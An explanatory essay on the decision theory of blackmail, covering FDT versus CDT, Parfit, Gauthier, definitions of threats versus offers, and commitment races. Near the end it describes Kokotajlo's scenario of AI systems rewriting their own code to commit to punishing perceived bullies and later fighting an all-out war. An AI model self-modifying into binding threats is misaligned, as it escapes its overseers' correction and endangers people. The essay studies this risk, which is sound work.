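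XOR Blackmail is not a threat, because the predictor did not put the termites in the house and will do nothing to the target if it refuses. Paying is good news about the termites but prevents no harm, whereas in Mechanical Blackmail it prevents a loss of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to show that anyone who can predict an EDT agent well enough can reliably take its money, which counts against EDT. But the case gives a target facing a real threat no reason to refuse, since CDT agents also turn down the termite letter and still pay real blackmailers.

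### Schwarz's case for paying

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He published his reasons in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose, he writes, that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, but you can avoid ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, so he considers it irrelevant that a refuser would probably have escaped the blackmail.

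Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. His example also requires an extremely accurate blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Hardly anyone could have good evidence of such accuracy, so an FDT agent in ordinary life would pay. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that reliable, and then the disagreement is real.

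The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a harsher example, called Bomb, which the forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells in modified form. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a visible live bomb. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it expected the person to choose the right-hand box. If it had expected them to choose the left-hand box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, even though the person will burn to death. No blackmailer is left to deter, so the case for this choice rests entirely on what would have happened if the predictor had expected it.

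Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing after the threat has arrived partly by considering what agents would do beforehand. CDT and EDT agents would both pay to bind themselves to refuse Mechanical Blackmail before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it should also be rational to act as though one had, without paying for the binding.

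Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a case from Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once there, she can't make them pay, and they gain nothing by paying. CDT and EDT agents would not pay, so she leaves them in the desert. Many people feel that a rescued traveller should pay, even though the rescue has already happened, just as the blackmail has when the letter arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gratitude may influence this intuition. The cases also differ because the traveller who pays has already benefited from being someone who pays, while a target who refuses after a mistaken threat may have gained nothing from being a refuser.

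Soares gives a different defence in the MIRI exchange, which predates Schwarz's review. To make a prediction, a blackmailer has to imagine the target holding the letter. If the target would refuse in the imagined situation, the blackmailer never makes it real. Soares sums this up as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". A reader made a similar argument in the comments on Schwarz's post, saying that you can't assume you are the real target and not a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. His answer seems the stronger one if the blackmailer can make mistakes, because a target who gets a letter by mistake and refuses really does lose $1,000,000.

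The reader's suggestion is more plausible if predicting someone involves creating a copy of their mind. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT but argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. Functionalists hold that anything that works the same way as a mind has the same experiences. On that view, the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that they were simulated. Neal concludes that a CDT agent facing such a predictor in Newcomb's problem should take one box, because its choice may cause the prediction.

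Applied to blackmail, this reasoning can support either paying or refusing. Suppose the blackmailer runs one perfect simulation, and the simulated target cares about what happens to the real one. In the running example, a target that expects to pay will think it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Refusing would then cost either 100 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 50, while paying costs 10, so the target pays. A target that expects to refuse can infer that the real target will never receive a threat. It must therefore be the simulated one, so refusing costs nothing. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, much as paying and refusing are both equilibria when a blackmailer can choose whether to look.

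### Do refusers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures it. Suppose a million payers and a million refusers meet the Mechanical Blackmailer when her error rate is 0.09%. She blackmails all the payers, who lose $1 billion in total, and 900 of the refusers, who lose $900 million. Refusers do better on average, but among the people who receive a letter, each refuser loses $1,000,000 while each payer loses $1,000.

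Schwarz thinks a better test of a decision theory is how its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. Agents that pay win easily on that test. He accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life should also count the problems it avoids because of how it makes decisions. Even then, he says, the best design would depend on the environment. If someone set out to punish FDT agents, for example, the engineer would be wise not to build one.

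Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. On their account, Mechanical Blackmail is fair because the blackmailer cares only whether the target would pay, not how it decides, but a problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT is unfair. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, though they have no formal definition of fairness.

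The definition is harder to apply than it looks. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The punishment depends only on behaviour, so the problem counts as fair, yet the FDT agent always loses. They want to classify this problem as unfair too but don't have a general way to do so. Schwarz makes the more basic objection that a CDT supporter can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the agent's payoff depends partly on what is already in the box, which it cannot control. Likewise, the target in Mechanical Blackmail cannot control a program that is already running. The outcome there depends only on the target's behaviour if the blackmailer's earlier prediction counts as depending on that behaviour, which is the point in dispute. Success in fair problems therefore cannot settle the dispute, although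 the idea of fairness does rule out some plainly rigged comparisons.

Schwarz offers a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse without any such rigging. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born. So FDT recommends having children, and if he follows it, he has a much worse life than a CDT agent would in his place.

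Defenders of FDT disputed this and his other objections in posts such as *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*. One reply is that the comparison gives the CDT son an FDT father. If fathers and sons followed the same theory, CDT fathers would mostly have stayed childless, so few CDT sons would exist to have better lives. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange over the case, argues that rational people may do worse than others in a world rigged against them. The two sides again disagree about whether to count people who never face the choice.

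### Supposing that a procedure gives a different answer

An FDT agent that is going to refuse has to consider what would happen if its procedure output "pay". But FDT treats the procedure as a mathematical function, which could no more give a different output for the same input than 2 + 2 could equal 5. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, but any claim follows from a mathematical falsehood. In Mechanical Blackmail, it would follow both that the blackmailer ran the program and that she did not, so the agent could not compare its options. Schwarz also asks what should happen to the procedure's outputs in other problems when the agent supposes a different output in this one. If they change too, an agent might pay a blackmailer because the change would bring some advantage in a different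 kind of decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of an account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, because people can reason sensibly about mathematical claims before anyone knows whether they are true. An FDT agent also needs to know only how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's output did. Their formula takes this as given, as a diagram of what depends on what. They say that finding a way to draw such diagrams from evidence is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

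*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* goes further, arguing that FDT gives no advice at all unless the predictor is running an exact simulation of you. Suppose the predictor runs a procedure similar to yours but not identical. It might be your brother's, or you might be Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, and the predictor might use its successor, Opus 4.7. FDT then needs to know whether the other procedure's output would have been different if yours had been, and the essay argues that there is no fact of the matter.

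Commenters replied that causal reasoning also has shaky foundations, but people use it anyway. One described two copies of a program, written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Someone can prove that the copies always behave alike, and so can infer one's output from the other's. This answers the objection when a proof is available, but it doesn't much help a person who wonders how far an acquaintance's hunch about them depends on their own reasoning.

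The difficulty matters little in Mechanical Blackmail, because the description of the case already fixes how the prediction depends on the choice. Outside such cases it is a serious gap. Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid part of it by supposing that it is the kind of agent that pays, which is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do pay. This does not answer his main objection, that a target who already has the letter should not be asking this question at all.

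### Pride in place of a policy

Schwarz points out that a target can refuse blackmail without following FDT. If it is so proud that it would rather see both sides ruined than submit, refusing is the better act even by CDT's standards. In the running example, paying gives −10 and refusing gives −100, so a CDT target refuses if avoiding the humiliation of paying is worth more than 90 to it. In Mechanical Blackmail, avoiding it would have to be worth more than $999,000. A blackmailer who can see this will predict refusal and leave the target alone, as she would an FDT agent. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about other people or has a vengeful streak than an FDT agent. He cites work by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn on how such attitudes might have evolved.

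Pride has an advantage over FDT in that a proud target refuses because paying would be worse, given what it cares about. It does not need to imagine that the letter never came. But pride is less flexible. An FDT agent pays if the blackmailer's error rate is too high or if she guesses its response from something unconnected with its reasoning. A proud target still refuses, and bears the full loss, even when she could never have known about its pride. Yudkowsky and Soares object to an agent sacrificing something to bind itself when it could simply do what it would have bound itself to do, and they could object to pride on the same grounds. Pride may still be easier for a human being to acquire than a settled belief in FDT.

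### Can a rational disposition make the act rational?

During the Cold War, philosophers argued about the same gap between policy and act from the threatener's side. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined someone who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would do only harm. Kavka held that it could be right to form this intention and wrong to carry it out. He also noticed that a rational and good person might be unable to form it without first making themselves a worse person, because they would know they would have no reason to retaliate when the time came.

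Gauthier rejected this separation in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He held that if adopting a policy of retaliation is the best choice, even allowing for the chance that it will fail, then carrying it out after it fails is also rational. An FDT agent reasons in much the same way when it accepts a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000. Soares and Fallenstein name a later paper by Gauthier as a forerunner of their idea of choosing policies.

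Parfit took the opposite side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The island story of the bomb and the coconut comes from section 8 of that book, where he calls the islander with the bomb a "threat-fulfiller" and the one who breaks free a "threat-ignorer". He argues that the threat-ignorer may have good reason to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, since the belief will set him free, but that this does not make the belief true. One could give the same reply to the argument that FDT must be correct because its followers prosper. Yudkowsky and Soares find this hard to accept, and ask whether we should really hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from people we love in case the theory makes their lives worse.

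Gauthier's later condition falls between these positions. It requires that one still have reason to think the disposition has made one's life go better. This supports the rescued traveller who pays the driver, because being someone who pays has saved their life, but not a target who refuses the first threat it ever receives. In the running example, a refuser who now loses 100 would need to have escaped at least ten earlier threats, each of which would have cost a payer 10, for refusing to have been worthwhile overall. An FDT agent refuses the first time, even without such a history.

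*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the dispute by dropping the claim that refusing is rational. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who predicts well. The essay proposes making a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it refuses out of something like loyalty to their past self, and can admit that refusing is irrational. The author expects this to lead to the same choices as FDT, including taking the box with the bomb, but still prefers the LessWrong view. The proposal doesn't dispute Parfit's judgment of the act, so the only remaining question is whether people can keep such a commitment.

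In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz discusses the principle that if a plan is rational to choose, it is rational to carry out, and notes that some forms of CDT violate it. He considers only cases in which the agent learns nothing relevant between choosing the plan and carrying it out. A target of blackmail does learn something relevant, because a plan to refuse that seemed to carry little risk when a threat was unlikely looks much riskier once one has arrived. The restricted principle therefore does not imply that the target should refuse.

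CDT and FDT agents can also disagree before any threat arrives, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a variant they call Retro Blackmail. The researcher has already obtained the agent's original source code, and the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself as a refuser before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent declines, because rewriting itself can't affect what the researcher predicts from the old code, and it wants to be able to pay if the virus comes. It might even give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten, since paying the $100 million demand would cost it $50 million less than refusing. An FDT agent rewrites itself, expecting the researcher to predict this from the old code.

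Few human beings are in this position. A person would be in it only if someone had predicted them in great detail before they first thought of committing themselves, and according to the essay on commitment, that is so unlikely that people can ignore it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a more ordinary way for a person's decision theory to affect a prediction about them. The predictor might observe eye movements, body language or brain activity that the theory had influenced. Becoming a refuser before the blackmailer looks would then cause a different prediction, so a CDT agent would have good reason to do it. A person can therefore decide today, on purely causal grounds, to refuse future blackmail. But if a blackmailer later misjudges them, CDT will recommend paying, and they will refuse only if the commitment has taken hold.

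## How is blackmail told apart from a trade or a warning?

Someone who decides in advance to refuse blackmail must be able to recognise it. They can't refuse every conditional demand, because trade consists of conditional demands too. A baker who gives bread only to people who pay makes the same kind of proposal as a robber who spares only people who pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) looked for a formal difference that would let a decision theory resist blackmail and still negotiate, but did not find one.

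A natural definition compares the target's options with a default. Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, describes blackmail as another agent's decision leaving the target with two options, both worse than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In a trade, the options are better than the default. The target in the running example has a default of 0 and must choose between −10 and −100, so the example is blackmail. But Nesov asks why the default should matter once it is no longer available. A patient choosing between an expensive drug and death may face the same two payoffs. Still, without a default, not blowing up someone's car would count as a gift to them.

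Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is only a name for the feeling that one should not cooperate. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail gives almost no guidance, because people would have to work out whether to refuse before they could call anything blackmail.

### What would happen if nothing could influence the target?

A commenter on Nesov's post suggested finding the default by working out what the other party would do if it did not think the target could respond to incentives. The proposal is a threat if the harm would not happen in that case. Otherwise, it is a warning or an offer to prevent the harm.

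In the running example, a blackmailer who thought nothing could make the target pay would get −1 for releasing the files and 0 for leaving the target alone. The blackmailer would keep the files private, so the demand is a threat. Now suppose a newspaper will buy the files, so releasing them gives their owner +5. The owner would sell them even if the target ignored every demand, so the target's default is −100. If the target pays for silence instead, it gets −10 and the owner gets +20. Both do better than they would without the deal, as in any trade.

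This test suits someone choosing a policy because it separates the harms that refusing can prevent from those it can't. Refusing can deter a blackmailer who targets only people likely to give in, but not the owner of letters that a newspaper is ready to publish. The size of the demand makes no difference. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky considered a blackmailer who will return some letters in exchange for an evening's conversation. This is still blackmail if publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, because they would not then threaten someone who ignores such threats.

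The wording of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a threat or a warning. "One more step, and you are dead!" might come from a gunman or from someone who has noticed a loose rock overhead. This example is from *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which began most of the modern debate. Nozick considers an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open, even with a union, and commits to closing only to frighten the workers, but it is a warning if the employer would rather close than deal with a union and only wants the workers to know.

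Philosophers disagree about an employer who really would close and who announces it in the hope of changing the vote. In a similar case, Nozick holds that a teacher who tells a lazy student he will fail, hoping to make him work, is giving a warning, because the teacher would fail him for not working even without having told him. One objection is that the teacher is still speaking to influence the student. The motive for speaking doesn't matter for a refusal policy, though, because workers who ignore an employer who really would close lose their jobs, however firmly they refuse.

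### Secrets, food, prices and debts

Under the counterfactual test, most threats to reveal a secret are blackmail, since few people would take the trouble to expose a stranger for nothing. These threats are harder to classify in law. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes someone who demands money from a celebrity for keeping quiet about an affair. Publishing the story would be lawful and so would selling information, yet most people think the demand should be a crime. The test avoids this puzzle because it depends on what the person would do rather than what they have a right to do, but it doesn't solve the puzzle for lawyers. A reporter who would publish anyway, but offers to stay silent for a fee, is a trader under the test and would still look like a blackmailer to most people.

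Selling food to the starving is harder to classify. A merchant who thought a hungry family would never pay might keep the food or sell it to someone else. The merchant's price is then an offer, though perhaps a shameful one, and a family that refused it on principle would starve without changing what the merchant did. A more generous merchant would have given the food to a family that would never pay, so asking for money makes the family worse off than it would have been. One commenter on Nesov's post thought selling food to people this poor is extortion in either case, because the merchant ought to give it to them.

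Another commenter imagined a bystander who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. Under the test, this is blackmail if the bystander is kind, because they would have saved the child anyway, and a trade if they are callous. People therefore have a reason to become callous, or even sadistic, so that their threats will look like offers. The commenter who proposed the test noticed this and suggested also applying it to the decision to become callous. Someone who became callous to extract money would not have done so if they had thought nothing could influence their targets, so their demand still counts as blackmail. The same reasoning covers a merchant who caused the famine by buying up all the grain.

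Whether a seller's commitment to a high price is a trade or a threat depends on what the buyer would refuse. In an example from the comments on Armstrong's post, a seller values an object at £9, a buyer values it at £1,000, and the seller commits to rejecting anything below £990. If the buyer would refuse to buy at any price, there would be no sale. Paying £990 is better for the buyer than no sale, so the proposal is a trade. If the buyer would refuse only to be influenced by the commitment, the seller would have had no reason to make it and might have sold for £500. Compared with that sale, the commitment threatens the buyer with the loss of a £500 gain. Yudkowsky treated the case as a problem of dividing the gains from trade, and left open whether a complete theory would treat blackmail as the same problem.

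A creditor who says she will sue may be making a threat or giving a warning. If she can recover £5,000 in court at a cost of £1,000, she will sue even if she expects her letter to have no effect, so the letter is a warning. If the debt is £500, suing would lose her money, and she would drop the matter if she expected the letter to have no effect. The letter is then a threat, even though she has a right to the money. A debtor who ignored all such letters might well save money, but that would not make ignoring them right. The test identifies demands that a reputation for refusing would discourage, and some of those demands are fair.

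English law looks instead at whether the person making the demand thinks it justified. Herring (2020), in *Criminal Law*, gives the example of Angelina, whose gardener has borrowed her bicycle and won't return it. She threatens not to pay his salary until he does. Herring concludes that this is apparently not blackmail, because she believes that both the demand and her way of enforcing it are warranted. One commenter on Nesov's post proposed a definition that leaves out such beliefs and uses only the parties' preferences, but noticed that it would oddly count punishing criminals as blackmail.

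### The Baron and the sandal

Armstrong also wrote a comic story about how hard blackmail is to define. A Baron has love letters that would embarrass both him and a Countess, and he gives them to an accomplice with orders to publish them unless she hands over a valuable vase. This is a standard case of blackmail because the plan would hurt the Baron if it failed, it makes sense only if it forces the Countess to do something for him, and she would rather he couldn't do it.

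The Countess then acquires a winged sandal, which is nearly worthless without its partner. The Baron remembers that they once saw the other sandal in a shop. He has no use for it, but he buys it before she can so that he can sell it to her for more. Armstrong points out that this fits the same description as the plan with the letters, and then varies the story. The Baron discovers that he already owns the sandal and has ordered his servants to give it to charity, so he cancels the donation. Later he hires the god Hephaestus to make a new sandal, which leaves Hephaestus too busy to make one for the Countess. After spending 19.98 silver pieces, he commits to accepting no less than 20, although he would profit at 19.99. Each of these acts would be pointless if the Countess were never going to pay, and she would prefer that he did none of them.

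The counterfactual test doesn't separate the sandal from the letters either. If the Baron had thought the Countess would never buy from him, he would have left the sandal in the shop, and she could have bought it there. A simpler test from the comments on Nesov's post is that people want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick them. The Countess would like the Baron to pick someone else, so by this test he is a threatener. Richard Kennaway argued in a comment on Armstrong's shorter post that she had never owned the sandal, so the Baron was at most cornering a market. Earlier in their exchange, Armstrong had suggested that ownership rules are one way the law chooses a default.

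What the Countess would have got without the Baron matters more to her choice of policy than whether his offer is called blackmail or a trade. Suppose the sandal is worth 500 silver pieces to her, the shop would charge 10 and the Baron charges 200. She gains 300 by buying from him. If he can predict that she will refuse to deal with people like him, he leaves the sandal in the shop, and she gains 490 if she finds it there. Refusing is the better policy if her chance of finding it is above 300/490, or about 61%. She has already seen it in the shop, so she should probably refuse. But a dealer who tracks down a sandal she would never have found does her a service, even though he too buys it only because she will pay.

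### Nozick, Frankfurt and the baseline

Philosophers call the situation with which they compare a proposal its baseline. For Nozick, a threat would make the consequences of an act worse than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer would make them better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one should look at the outcome the recipient likes less. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, and normally nobody hurts people for keeping their wallets, so the robber is making a threat. Someone who refuses a travel agent gets no holiday, which is normal, so the travel agent is making an offer. (Nozick's account of coercion is narrower, because it requires the target to give in. A target who always refuses may receive threats, but nobody ever coerces it.)

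"Normal" can mean either usual or right, and Nozick gives an example in which the two meanings lead to different answers. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counts it as a threat. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference this role. Under the counterfactual test, the proposal is an offer, because the owner would have beaten the slave anyway. Calling it an offer means only that refusing won't spare the slave a beating, and doesn't excuse the owner.

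The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected Nozick's baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than in the usual course of events, but is only making a poorer offer. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, explains that Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the person making it had never intervened. Without the merchant, customers would have no goods to buy, so even the higher price is an offer.

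Frankfurt's comparison removes the other party's involvement, whereas the counterfactual test removes only their hope of influencing the target. Without the kind bystander at the pond, the child drowns, so Frankfurt's comparison makes the demand for $1,000 look like an offer. The counterfactual test suggests it is a threat, because a kind bystander with no hope of being paid would have saved the child. Frankfurt can still call the demand a threat, because he adds that withholding a benefit is a threat when someone badly needs it, cannot readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price. By that rule, a merchant who overcharges a starving family may also be making a threat.

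This seems closer to how people use the word, but it makes the definition depend on what price is fair. In *Coercion* (1987), the standard modern treatment, Alan Wertheimer goes further and compares a proposal with how well off the recipient ought to be, often by asking whether it would violate their rights. That may be the right question for a court, but a starving family deciding whether to refuse also needs to know what the merchant will do next, which it can't learn from its rights.

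### Making the harm look like the default

Kennaway thought the baseline was an objective fact, namely how things stood before the negotiation. Armstrong replied that people rarely agree on the baseline, especially if they have dealt with each other for a long time. When firefighters go on strike, for example, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. The city's baseline may be normal service at the current wage, while the union's may be the wage it thinks its members deserve.

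Another of Armstrong's examples is easier to settle. Someone agrees to make a car for £100, and the contract doesn't specify the colour. The buyer much prefers black, and green paint costs far more, but the maker demands extra money not to paint the car green. A maker with no hope of extra money would use the cheap black paint, so this is blackmail. The test works well here because both sides can see that painting the car green would be expensive for the maker.

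A blackmailer can make the baseline less clear by starting the harm before making the demand. Once the automatic device is set to release the files on Friday, the blackmailer can present a demand for payment as an offer to stop it. The target then has to compare that offer with what would have happened without the device. David Zimmerman makes a similar point about an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. The job may be better than nothing, but if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman would compare it with the life the worker could have had by leaving. In a long conflict, each side can choose a starting date that makes the other look like the aggressor.

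Even the standard case of blackmail looks like a trade if we treat the threat being carried out as the baseline. Suppose publishing some letters would cost the blackmailer £1 and the target £100. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Armstrong's post, observed that keeping the letters private then creates a gain of £101, which the two can divide. He thought this still feels like blackmail because the obvious way to divide the gain is for the blackmailer to destroy the letters and ask for nothing.

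A blackmailer can also lie about the source of the harm. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined someone who claims to have discovered a third person's plan to hurt you and offers to prevent it if you cover the expense. Or the blackmailer in the running example might invent a newspaper that wants the files. Suppose the target can't tell such blackmailers from real sellers, who really would sell the files but would accept the same payment for silence. If the blackmailers are selective and predict accurately, only real sellers will harm a target who always refuses. Paying is then the better policy if real sellers make up more than 10% of the people who might approach the target. A convincing story could easily push the target's estimate above that. But once every blackmailer tells the story, hearing it is no longer evidence that someone is a real seller, and the target has to rely on what it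 knows about how common real sellers are.

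## What if the blackmailer commits to ignoring refusal?

Besides telling a false story, a blackmailer can try to collect from someone who refuses all blackmail by committing to make the threat even when it foresees a refusal. Its reason is much the same as the target's reason for committing to refuse. The case for refusing assumes that a blackmailer who foresees a refusal will stay away, and a blackmailer with this commitment will not.

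In one thought experiment, a newly elected mayor has dark secrets that several people plan to exploit, with the same payoffs as in the running example. Hypnotic suggestions in this world are unbreakable, so the mayor livestreams a session in which a hypnotist implants the suggestion never to give in to blackmail. The would-be blackmailers now expect −1 from a threat and 0 from doing nothing, so they give up. Soon every new mayor does the same. Then, on election night, one winner receives a video of the local crime boss under hypnosis, accepting the suggestion to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor has been to the hypnotist. This mayor would now lose 100 by going to the hypnotist and 10 by paying, and so decides to pay.

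Either side can commit itself without a hypnotist. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, a forum post about the book, quotes Schelling's remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. In the running example, a fine of more than 90 for paying would make refusal the better choice even with the automatic device in place. The post also quotes an example of a firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency and so can no longer hear its debtors' pleas or threats. A blackmailer could likewise give the job to someone who never asks whether the target has committed to refusing.

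Suppose each side chooses a policy. The blackmailer can be selective or indiscriminate. The target can refuse everyone, or it can pay only blackmailers who would have threatened it even if it were sure to refuse. The blackmailer's payoff is listed first.

| | Target refuses everyone | Target pays only indiscriminate blackmailers |
|---|---|---|
| Selective blackmailer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Indiscriminate blackmailer | −1, −100 | +20, −10 |

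These numbers are the same as in the original game, where the blackmailer either left the target alone or installed the device, and the target either refused or paid. Only the labels have changed, from acts to policies. The two main equilibria are still a firm target with a selective blackmailer, and a target that pays with an indiscriminate blackmailer. If the blackmailer's policy is already fixed, refusing everyone is never better for the target than making the exception. Firmness helps only if it changes which policy the blackmailer adopts. A firm target loses 100 when it faces an indiscriminate blackmailer, while a target that makes the exception loses 10, so firmness is better only if it dissuades more than nine in ten of the blackmailers who would otherwise have become indiscriminate.

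Parfit noticed this gap in the story of the island and the bomb. The enslaved islander escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats, and Parfit says of the person with the bomb, "Foolishly, you have not threatened that you would ignore this change."

### The Baron's four tactics

The Baron and Countess first appeared in Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), which models when a committed blackmailer wins. Armstrong credits the model to Yudkowsky, who presented it at a workshop. The Baron and the Countess are having an affair, and each loses 100 if it comes out. If she pays him for his silence, she loses 10 and he gains 10.

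The Countess can pay or not pay. The Baron acts after her, so he can choose a tactic in advance, meaning a rule that gives his response to each of her choices. He has four:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | What she does | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Stays silent | Doesn't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Doesn't pay | −100, −100 |
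| Not-a-word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Doesn't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stays silent | Reveals | Pays | +10, −10 |

The Baron compares the tactics by asking what the Countess would do if she knew he had adopted each one. Under the first three, paying either causes the exposure or has no effect on it, so she keeps her money. Paying prevents exposure only under the last tactic, blackmail, so he chooses it, she pays, and nobody learns of the affair.

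If the Baron can commit to the revelation and is certain that she will pay, it doesn't matter how much the revelation would hurt him. Armstrong even has him threaten to burn down his own palace and boil himself in tar as well. Once he has any doubt, his own losses matter. With 10 to gain and 100 to lose, he should make the threat only if the chance of refusal is below 10/110, or about 9%. Adding the palace would lower that threshold further.

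The Baron wins because the Countess treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence. He chooses it by working out how she will respond, and she then picks the better of her two options. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem is in the same position. Its rule makes the contents of the closed box depend on your choice, and that rule is already in place when you choose.

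The Countess and the Baron can't both hold this position. To hold it, the Countess would have to choose her policy by working out how the Baron would respond, and he would have to treat her policy as fixed. But he is choosing his tactic to change what she does, so he doesn't treat her policy as fixed. If each tried to choose by simulating the other, they might never reach a decision.

Someone else could commit to a rule that the Baron has to take as given. Armstrong gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke, who threatens to shoot the Baron if he adopts blackmail or blabbermouth and promises to leave him alone otherwise. If the Baron does take this rule as given, he keeps quiet. But the Baron might also have a brother, who could threaten the Archduke in the same way.

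Armstrong assumes that the Baron has the better position and doesn't explain how he got it. The first version of Armstrong's post said that the Countess couldn't raise herself into the better position. A commenter replied that the workshop had reached no such conclusion, and that only a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. The Countess could instead decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does. Armstrong also imagines the two as programs that can read each other's code. If the Baron read this decision in hers, he would get −100 from blackmail and 0 from silence. In Armstrong's sketch, the Baron's program first checks that the Countess will accept his behaviour as fixed, but the sketch doesn't specify what he does if she won't. If he threatened her anyway, they would both get −100.

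Like Schelling, one reader of the post concluded that a target's commitment helps only if the blackmailer knows of it first. "Who precommits first wins," the reader wrote. If all such commitments are public, receiving a threat means the Countess hadn't committed to refusing.

Another reader objected that a program can't commit "first", because its code already determines what it will do in every situation, including when it hears of someone else's commitment. A third suggested that the Countess should be programmed to pay only blackmailers who would threaten a known refuser and whom nobody, themselves included, deliberately made that way. This rule is aimed at people like the crime boss, who went to the hypnotist to get round refusers. He would have had no reason to go if he had foreseen that the mayor would follow the rule, but if he didn't foresee it, the mayor loses 100 by following it.

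### Commitment races

If committing first brings an advantage, both sides have reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the commitment races problem. It affects agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

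Committing first means committing before learning what the other side has committed to, which need not mean committing earlier in time. An agent that learns of the other side's commitment can only make the best of it, so it would have done better to commit before finding out. It can find out by watching the other side or by thinking about what someone in that position would do. Each side therefore has a motive to commit before it has thought much about the other, when it is most likely to commit to something foolish.

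Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, so when they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war, though each had only meant to defend itself. Kokotajlo worries about AI systems in particular because they could bind themselves by altering their code, whereas people find it hard to make a commitment they can't later abandon.

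A target could try to stay out of the race by refusing to look. In Chicken, a driver who is known to be wearing a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so the other driver has no reason to do it. Similarly, the mayor could let it be known that mayors never open videos from the crime boss. But this protects the mayor only if the crime boss pays attention to it. The crime boss can also refuse to look, by going to the hypnotist without finding out whether the mayor will watch. If both then stand firm, the secrets come out.

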